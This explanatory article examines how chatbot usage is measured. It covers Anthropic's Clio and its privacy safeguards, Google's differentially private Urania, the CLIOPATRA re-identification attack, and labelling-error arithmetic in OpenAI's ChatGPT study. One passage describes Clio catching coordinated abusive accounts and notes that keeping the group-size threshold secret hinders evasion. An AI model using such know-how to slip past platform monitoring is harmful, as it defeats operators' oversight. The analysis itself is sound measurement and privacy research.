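If 4% of all conversations were in Japanese but 10% of those about elder care were, the ratio would be 2.5, meaning that elder care was 2.5 times as common among Japanese conversations as among all conversations. It could still be rare among them. If elder care made up 0.2% of all conversations, it would make up only 0.5% of the Japanese ones, and their most common topic might well be coding.

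In the real data, elder care and ageing populations were over-represented in both Japanese and Chinese. The exact ratios are less certain because several groups can cover the same topic, and each may have a different mix of languages. The researchers also sampled Claude's replies and then kept one copy of each conversation, so a conversation with 20 replies was about 20 times as likely to be in the sample as a conversation with one. As a result, topics that people discuss at length count for more.

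### Questions that need another run

Clio can't answer the California question, because Tamkin and colleagues excluded analysis by geography as a privacy measure. Clio's instructions to omit proper nouns also make it a poor way to find out which films, companies or public figures people discuss most, although many WildChat-AQA questions are of that kind.

Clio can also scatter a subject across many groups if it groups conversations by a different facet. If the facet is the user's request, conversations with people who have money worries will end up in groups about cheap recipes, job applications and rent. No group will be called "money worries", and most of the summaries won't mention these worries. Each conversation also belongs to only one group. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, so some of what they contain goes uncounted.

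An analyst who thinks to look for money worries can run Clio again with a facet for them. Clio rereads the transcripts each time, so the earlier summaries don't limit the new run. It can also filter conversations before grouping them. Ahead of the 2024 US election, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku answer yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and grouped only those that did. This works like the semantic filter in LOTUS. Clio still can't cover a condition that nobody has asked about yet.

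Clio is cheap to run again. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81, including $45.00 for extracting one facet, $3.75 for naming the groups, and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. At that rate, a million conversations would cost about $490.

The estimate for naming groups looks low. It allows about 1,000 input tokens per group, but Claude reads 100 summaries to name each one, which comes to 10,000 tokens at the paper's assumed 100 tokens per summary. Correcting this would add about $27, bringing the total to $76. Most of that would still be spent on reading the transcripts, and each extra facet that needs a model adds roughly another $45.

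### What the 94% accuracy means

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system from start to finish on conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then whole conversations within each, producing 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the transcripts without being given the categories. The researchers then gave it the list of 20, and it assigned each group to one of them.

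Clio put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, both when writing and when analysing the transcripts.

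These results are good evidence that the steps work together and that Clio handles many languages. They are weaker evidence about real conversations, which often move between subjects, because Claude wrote each transcript to fit a single topic and a model from the same family then had to identify that topic. Clio also had the correct list of categories for the last step, which it doesn't have in normal use. When Clio generated its own categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many conversations about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

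Equal-sized categories would also make the totals look more accurate than they would be in practice. Suppose Clio mislabels 6% of conversations and spreads the errors evenly over the other 19 categories. A category with a true share of 5% loses 0.3 points and gains 0.3 points, so its total comes out exactly right. A category with a true share of 1% would come out at

0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 99% ÷ 19 = 1.25%

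which is a quarter too high. Rare topics are therefore harder to measure than the test suggests, even if the accuracy stays at 94%.

The researchers also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, but half of the summaries were of conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. In the other half, which were chosen at random, 93% were accurate. Most errors were in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. In a review of 5,904 assignments to groups, about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

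That review measured precision but not recall. A group of 970 conversations about bread and 30 about something else has high precision, but its size underestimates interest in bread if another group contains 500 more bread conversations.

### Accounts that looked harmless one at a time

Clio has a clearer advantage when a problem is visible only across many conversations. In late September 2024, it grouped together a large number of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. Asking for keywords is an ordinary marketing task, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff authorised to investigate abuse then examined the accounts, found that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them.

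None of these contained anything that a classifier checking one conversation at a time should flag. Simple text matching could also have missed them. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the networks they found used formats that would have evaded it. Clio's summaries leave out differences in format, which helps it group such requests. But the summaries also make a thousand spam accounts look much like a thousand small businesses, so investigators still needed the account records to tell them apart.

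When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off some of the privacy protections. These runs keep small groups, skip the final privacy audit, and allow a few authorised staff to trace results back to accounts. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groupings.

The successes don't show how many networks Clio misses. A small network may never get its own group, and Tamkin and colleagues keep *k* secret partly because knowing it would help abusers work out how much traffic they could send without standing out. They also warn that Clio can't prove a kind of abuse is absent.

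Comparing groups of conversations can also show where other safety tools fail. The researchers had Claude rate each conversation's potential harm from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's existing classifiers flagged its conversations. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexual content and had wrongly flagged CV advice and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. Repeated errors across a group suggest a fault that engineers can fix, whereas a single error could be random.

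### What the privacy protections remove

In ordinary research, Clio applies four privacy protections before an analyst sees the results. The summarising model leaves out identifying details. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. The model that describes each group is instructed to exclude private information, and another model then audits the descriptions and removes any that still contain it.

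Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how identifiable the text was. About 10% of the transcripts contained information that could identify a person or a small group or organisation, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

The minimum group sizes have the largest effect on what an analyst can find out. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and one conversation in 10,000 is about a particular side effect of a medicine. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of these, and Clio would drop a group containing only them. Reaching the minimum would take a sample of about 500,000, and *k*-means would have to put all of the side-effect conversations in the same group.

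The 25 conversations could also end up in a larger group about medicines. They would count towards its size, but its name probably wouldn't mention them, because the instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. Either way, the analyst wouldn't learn about the side effect.

A minimum group size also affects some communities more than others. Clio writes its summaries in English, so a concern that appears in many languages can form a single group large enough to keep, but a concern found only among Georgian speakers has to reach the same minimum from far fewer conversations.

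### Three outside studies in 2026

Until recently, only Anthropic's staff could use Clio on Claude's conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers saw groups and totals but not the transcripts. They could also use a new kind of facet, with fixed or numeric answers that the system tallies.

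A laboratory at Stanford University studied how people divide work with Claude. It found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. A group at the University of Oxford found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR, which evaluates AI models, is studying how much time Claude Code saves programmers, and its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

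All of these results depend on Claude's judgements about the conversations, and some judgements are easier to check than others. METR found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. Nobody has published a similar check of Claude's judgements in the Oxford study about how users felt. Anthropic warns against citing Clio's original accuracy figures for such questions, because those figures cover only topics.

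The wording of a facet can create a finding. If a facet's question is what Claude did wrong and "nothing" isn't an option, Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The group's description may then exaggerate the fault, for example by calling agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. In the Stanford result, a slightly stricter definition of "consequential" could change "over half" to "under half".

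A researcher would ordinarily catch such mistakes by reading some of the conversations. The outside groups couldn't do this, so they tested their questions on WildChat first. Anthropic reports that this helped only partly, because some questions that worked on WildChat's more casual conversations gave misleading categories on Claude's.

### Urania: a guarantee in place of instructions

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on each protection working when it is needed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) wanted a guarantee that would hold however the model behaved. In *URANIA*, they built a similar system with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the output.

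Let *x* and *x*′ be two collections that are identical except that one has an extra conversation. A randomised procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* close to zero, adding your conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone reading the output could therefore learn almost nothing about whether your conversation was included. A larger *ε* allows a bigger difference.

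Urania begins like Clio, by summarising and embedding each conversation. It then adds noise in three places:

1. It finds the centres of the groups with a noisy version of *k*-means, at a cost of *ε*_c.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that fall below a threshold, at a cost of *ε*_size.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent, at a cost of *ε*_hist.

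A model then describes each group from its keywords alone, without seeing any summaries. This last step costs nothing, because processing an output that is already private can't reveal any more about the conversations. The keyword step counts only once, however many groups there are, because each conversation is in only one of them. The guarantee for the whole procedure is the sum of its parts:

*ε* = *ε*_c + *ε*_size + *ε*_hist, and *δ* = *δ*_c

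where *δ*_c comes from the clustering step. If the keyword list also comes from the private conversations, making it adds to the total. In the main experiments, that added 1.

### How much the noise costs

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M. They compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio and measured the share of topics that Urania recovered. The totals below leave out the 1 for the keyword list.

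| Setting | *ε*_c + *ε*_hist + *ε*_size | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0.078 |

Even "high privacy" is a rather loose guarantee. With the keyword list included, *ε* is 5, so in the worst case one conversation could make a result 148 times as likely, though the real effect is usually much smaller. Urania still loses more than nine-tenths of the topics to provide this guarantee.

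With *ε*_size = 1, the noise in a group's size has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hardly matters in a group of 150. The damage comes from finding and naming the groups. Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to the noisy clustering, which left about 300 groups at high privacy, compared with 3,700 at very low privacy.

Keyword counts also need more noise than group sizes, because one conversation can change five of them. At high privacy, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. With 200 keywords on the list, it will usually raise the count of at least one irrelevant keyword by 20 or more, which could rank it above a keyword that is common in the group.

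The fixed list loses information even without noise. One user asked whether the assistant speaks Russian. The simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on the list. A model judge still rated Urania's descriptions better in 62% to 70% of comparisons, apparently because their wording was neat and general. When it scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

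If a company chose its categories in advance, as OpenAI did in its study of ChatGPT, it could skip the noisy clustering and naming and add noise only to the totals. This noise would make the totals for large categories only slightly less accurate. But the company would lose the chance to discover a category nobody expected.

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone with ten conversations in the collection could have an effective *ε* ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

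### Can group descriptions leak?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether descriptions of groups can reveal private information. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one. With a minimum group size of 25 and a filter for identifying patterns, none did.

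Clio wasn't part of this test, and it is instructed to write paraphrases without personal details, so the high rate doesn't apply to it. The drop to zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because the filter searched specifically for strings like the planted ones.

The protection cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%. The remaining groups contained 93% of the planted strings, which suggests that they also held about 93% of the conversations. The protection would therefore have little effect on an analysis of the leading topics, but it would remove much of what the system had found about unusual concerns.

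*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) examines a deliberate attack by an outsider. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and ran it on WildChat conversations mixed with invented medical ones, so no real user was at risk. With 1,000 conversations and Claude models, an attacker who already knew a person's age, sex and one symptom could identify the diagnosis in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from those facts. In a larger test with 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the diagnosis with confidence in only 2% of cases, but all of those diagnoses were correct.

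In this study, the automated audit flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had given away a diagnosis, across four families of models. Tamkin and colleagues had measured the auditor's accuracy at 98%, but they tested it on examples into which they had inserted invented private details. A model checking for names and addresses treats an age, a sex or an illness as harmless.

Urania resisted the attack better. Even with a very loose *ε* of 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right when the system used Claude models, compared with 100% for Clio. At *ε* = 50, the figure was 65%.

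When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an outside privacy audit. Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the descriptions in the three pilot studies but couldn't. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, but not to any person.

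That is reassuring about the descriptions Anthropic has released, but less so about tampering during data collection, because the specialists worked only from the finished results. Anthropic considers such tampering possible but far too difficult for the likely reward, since an outsider wouldn't know a study's question or when it was sampling conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might have that information.

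In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy blog, Ted suggests that Clio may not need differential privacy if its results stay inside a company with good security. But Ted also argues that a system's makers should specify which attackers they have in mind before calling it privacy-preserving. Anthropic has now done so in a threat model published with the pilot. It has also published the pilot's results, so Ted's argument about internal results no longer applies to those studies.

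For future studies, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. A higher minimum should make it harder to link a description to a particular tool or a small set of people. But unless the samples also grow, it will hide more of the unusual concerns that open-ended grouping is meant to find.

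## OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use: how labelling errors become wrong totals

Clio's groups change from run to run, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. OpenAI used fixed categories to study its own chatbot in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). A model sorted about 1.1 million messages into the categories, and the paper reports each category's share. With that many messages, sampling error is tiny. Labelling errors are a bigger problem, because a larger sample doesn't reduce them.

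### One message from each conversation

The researchers randomly sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. They left out business and education accounts, banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of model training, had given their age as under 18 or weren't logged in.

An automated tool removed personal details, then GPT-5-mini labelled each message. The model's input included the ten previous messages, since a message like "10 more" makes no sense alone. It used the text of the messages, cut to 5,000 characters each, rather than summaries, and nobody on the team read any of that text.

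GPT-5-mini labelled each message in several ways. One label showed whether the message was probably part of the user's work. Another showed whether the user wanted information or advice (Asking), wanted the chatbot to produce something (Doing), or neither (Expressing). A third put the request into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics.

Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Three topics (Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing) made up about 77% of use. Computer programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. OpenAI reports these figures as shares of messages, but if every conversation was equally likely to be sampled, a conversation with 40 messages counted no more than a conversation with one.

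OpenAI now publishes regular updates called Signals. For the first version, it applied the same prompts to 100,000 messages a month and added random noise to the results for privacy. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the data showed work-related use falling steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. In *From asking to doing* (2026), OpenAI calls multimedia the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. The 2025 paper reported just over 7% for July 2025, so the growth over a year was modest. The October 2026 version, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers use up to September 2026.

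### Checking the labels against people's

Since nobody could read the ChatGPT messages, Chatterji and colleagues tested their labelling prompts on WildChat, where they could compare the model's labels with people's. They report a high correlation between the two. A post on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed. That is an average of about six conversations for each of the 24 categories. A category with a 2% share would have about three, far too few to measure its error rate.

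Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, provide a separate check. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their ChatGPT histories for payment. GPT-5-mini labelled the conversations with an adapted version of OpenAI's prompt. One of the researchers then labelled 194 of the conversations without seeing the model's answers.

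Agreement varied between categories. The F1 score was 0.84 for Asking and 0.77 for Doing. For Expressing, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that the researcher had put in the category, but only 35% of all those it flagged had the researcher's label. Many users share something personal while asking for help, such as listing their symptoms before asking what a medicine does. The model often labelled these conversations Expressing when the researcher labelled them Asking.

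The two percentages are enough to estimate how inflated the total is:

true share = observed share × precision ÷ recall

An observed share of 20% would become 20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78, or about 9%. This result doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's figures, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella changed the definition of Expressing. OpenAI uses the label for whatever is neither Asking nor Doing, while they use it for sharing emotions, statements or reflections.

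Even the study's best classifier overstated how much people used ChatGPT for work. It used a prompt from Anthropic to sort conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and was right 88% of the time (kappa 0.82). It made about 23 errors in 194 conversations, and 15 of them were personal conversations labelled as work. The other eight errors could not have offset all 15, even if every one was a work conversation given another label, so the classifier overstated work by at least three percentage points in this sample. That matters for a category with about a fifth of all conversations. Correcting the error would strengthen the paper's conclusion that work is a minority of use.

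### Why 98% accuracy can triple a total

Two error rates determine the total for a category. Sensitivity (another name for recall) is the share of conversations with a property that the model flags. Specificity is the share of conversations without the property that it correctly leaves unflagged. Then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms.

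Suppose 1% of conversations mention self-harm, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It correctly flags 0.9% of all conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99%, which is 1.98% of the total. The model labels 97.9% of conversations correctly, but the observed share is 2.88%, nearly three times the true share, and about two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms.

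A less accurate model can give a better total if its misses and false alarms cancel. If the true share is 20%, sensitivity 80% and specificity 95%, the model misses 4% of all conversations and wrongly flags another 4%. It labels only 92% of conversations correctly, but the observed share is exactly 20%. The errors would also cancel for Clio's equal-sized categories, but for a rare property false alarms usually outnumber misses.

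Trends are distorted too. If mentions of self-harm doubled to 2%, the observed share would rise only from 2.88% to 3.76%. An analyst would report an increase of about 30% when the true increase was 100%. The change in percentage points is much closer, at 0.88 instead of 1. With constant error rates, the formula multiplies every change in points by

sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 0.88 here. This is reassuring about the fall in ChatGPT's work share. If the error rates stayed the same over the year, the true fall was at least as large as the 20 points reported.

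We can also use the formula to estimate how far a published share could be from the true one. OpenAI's figure for relationships and personal reflection is 1.9%. The true share would be about 1% if the model's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 99%, or 3.8% if the model misses half of these messages and never applies the label wrongly. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure with another researcher's earlier estimate that therapy and companionship are the most common use of generative AI. For the true share to be even 10%, the model would have to miss about four in five such messages. The true share could plausibly be half or double the published 1.9%, but it is unlikely to be large enough to make this a leading use.

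### Correcting the total

If the error rates are known, we can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To estimate the error rates, people label a small sample. Suppose they find 200 conversations with the property and 1,000 without it, and the model flags 180 of the first group and 20 of the second. Sensitivity is then 90% and specificity 98%, and the corrected share is

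(0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 ÷ 0.88 = 1%

The correction recovers the true share, but when the property is rare, the result is sensitive to small changes in the number of false alarms. If the model had wrongly flagged 25 of the 1,000 instead of 20, the corrected share would be 0.4%. If it had flagged 15, the share would be 1.6%. Differences of that size easily arise by chance. With 30 false alarms, the corrected share would be negative.

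Checking only the flagged conversations takes less work, but it can't measure recall, the share of true cases the model found, which the correction also needs. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often users question a chatbot's answer. A model classified 28.7% of the relevant replies as checking or challenging the answer. A person then reviewed 200 replies of each kind and agreed with the model on about 90%. Nobody reviewed the replies the model had passed over, so the review can't measure recall, as Biswas and Lin acknowledge. The true figure is about 28.7% if the model found 90% of the true cases, but about 43% if it found only 60%.

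**Prediction-powered inference** works like the control variate described earlier, except that people label the random sample instead of a large model doing so. The basic version takes the share of the whole collection that the model flags and subtracts the model's average error in the sample. Suppose the model flags 2.88% of the whole collection. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it flags 144, while people find the property in only 50. The model is too high by 94 in 5,000, or 1.88 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.88% − 1.88% = 1%. If the sample is random and the human labels are right, the margin of error is valid however poor the model is, though a poor model widens it. In this example the basic version's margin is 0.40 points, compared with 0.28 from the 5,000 human labels alone. A refined version gives the model's labels less weight and reduces the margin to 0.24. The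 gain is larger for common properties. With a true share of 30%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the refined version needs less than a third as many human labels to match the precision of using human labels alone.

Chatterji and colleagues couldn't have used prediction-powered inference, because it requires somebody to read a random sample of the messages, which their privacy rule didn't allow. They could have applied the first correction with error rates measured on WildChat, but those rates may not hold for ChatGPT, whose users write about different things.

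### When the error rates change

The first correction assumes that the model makes errors at the same rate in the labelled sample as in the collection. Suppose the true share stays at 1% for two months, but specificity falls from 98% in the first month to 97% in the second because users start writing longer messages. The observed share rises from 2.88% to 3.87%. An analyst who corrects the second month with the first month's error rates gets 2.1% and reports that mentions of self-harm have doubled.

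Something similar may have happened with Expressing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that its share rose from a few percent to a fifth or more over three years. If the classifier flagged 15% of conversations as Expressing over the whole period, with a precision of 35%, about 10% of all conversations were false alarms. But it flagged only a few percent in the early months, so the false-alarm rate must have been lower then, and some of the reported rise comes from additional false alarms.

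The 35% precision is a rough estimate from few flagged conversations, but a precision of 50% would lead to the same conclusion. The extra false alarms may also reflect a real change, if users increasingly mention personal matters while asking for help. That would be worth reporting, but it is different from a rise in conversations whose main purpose is to express something.

Comparisons between countries or languages have the same problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's work classifier was right 94% of the time for India and 84% for Nigeria, but with about 50 conversations checked in each country, that gap could be due to chance. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which sorted health questions from four countries into 12 types, found 82% agreement between the model and a person overall, but less than 80% in one of the countries. An analyst comparing groups needs a labelled sample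 from each group that is large enough to measure that group's error rates. Comparing months requires the same for each month, so a reliable trend takes considerably more labelling than a single total.

### The categories themselves

Human labels can't correct for the choice of categories, because the labellers use the same definitions as the model. OpenAI's scheme puts a request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times under Seeking Information and a request for a personal marathon training plan under Practical Guidance, but another scheme could put both under sport.

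Broad categories can also hide what people in a particular place use a chatbot for. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled each country's conversations with OpenAI's categories and also grouped them by similarity. The largest group in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English (7.2% of conversations), and the second largest in Nigeria was current affairs (7.0%). OpenAI's scheme has a category for translation but none for specific language pairs, and it would put much of the current affairs group under "specific information", along with any other factual question.

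Having a model write the categories doesn't make them neutral. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same workplace interviews. They asked each model to write a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and rules, for each of the interviews' six themes, which produced 48 codebooks. They told the models to use as few well-separated categories as would cover the material, but the models' averages ranged from 15 to 25 categories per codebook.

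Each model then labelled 13,166 passages three times with its own codebook and three times with one written by Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model averaged 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model. Agreement between different models using the shared codebook was only about 0.69. An analyst could therefore get nearly the same totals from two runs of one model but different totals from another model.

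Tamme and colleagues had no human codebook for comparison, so they can't say which model's categories were best. Each model also produced only one codebook per theme, so some of the variation in length might disappear with repeated runs. The study is still a good reason to repeat an analysis with a second model and a second set of categories before publishing a ranking.

The share of conversations classed as work can depend heavily on how work is defined. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's scheme to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat and classed 61.1% as work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global data. But they describe work as including academic and productivity-oriented activity, while OpenAI's prompt uses the term "work/employment". The 37.3% is itself well above the 27% in the 2025 paper for June 2025, probably because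 the two figures cover different months.

We expect that difference to affect Practical Guidance most, because it includes tutoring. Ma and colleagues classed 80% of Practical Guidance as work, while the OpenAI figures they cite imply about 32%. Some of the gap between Australia and the world could therefore come from homework being classed as work.

### Conversations that aren't in the collection

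Even with perfect labels and ideal categories, the totals describe only the conversations in the collection. In the OpenAI study, Technical Help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT, which the sample doesn't cover. People could have been using AI for much more programming while programming's share of ChatGPT messages fell.

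The public collections have larger gaps, because their users came to a research site or chose to publish a conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison of Bing Copilot with WildChat isolates this fairly well, since the same model applied the same categories to both. "Information gathering", meaning research that goes beyond looking up a fact, rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of Copilot conversations but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat, so anyone using WildChat alone to infer the trend on Copilot would have got its direction wrong.

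Some of that difference could have other causes. The Copilot data covers six months of 2024, while the WildChat data starts in 2023, and the model's error rates may differ between the two. But in WildChat, text generation grew from 22.8% of conversations to 55.3%, which necessarily reduced the share of everything else. On Copilot it grew only from 6.1% to 11.6%.

Even on one service, a trend can come from a change in who is using it. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little, and that most of the overall trends came from new users with different habits. ChatGPT seems to have been different. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work use mainly to changes within groups of users who signed up at the same time, rather than to new users.

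Doing made up 74.8% of the Australian WildChat conversations and 39.8% of OpenAI's messages. Ma and colleagues suggest this may reflect a local pattern of use, though they warn that the comparison isn't controlled. Much of the difference seems to come from WildChat itself, judging by their figures for other countries. Using the same method, they classed 53.0% of Canadian, 51.0% of American and 40.9% of British WildChat conversations as work, all above OpenAI's global 37.3%.

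Another problem with their trend is that automated requests may have caused some of the rise in Self-Expression, which Ma and colleagues read as people using chatbots for more personal purposes. Self-Expression was mostly below 10% until late 2024, then reached 60% of the Australian conversations in June 2025. This rise came in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson left out because of automated requests. Greetings and chitchat, which count as Self-Expression, averaged 1.05 turns in the Australian data, so programs may have sent many of them.

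Collections of shared conversations are also selective because people choose which conversations to share. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users tested, revised or extended ideas. In conversations about coding, such messages made up 5.4% of users' messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 9.2% in WildChat and 15.2% in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had made public. ShareChat's users may be unusually thoughtful, but people may also share their more interesting conversations. If so, the same person would look more thoughtful in ShareChat than in their full history.

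Donated histories avoid that problem because they include the dull conversations, but they still depend on who agrees to donate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people through a site for paid online tasks, and about two-thirds were men. Ways to earn money online were among the five largest topics in both India and Pakistan.
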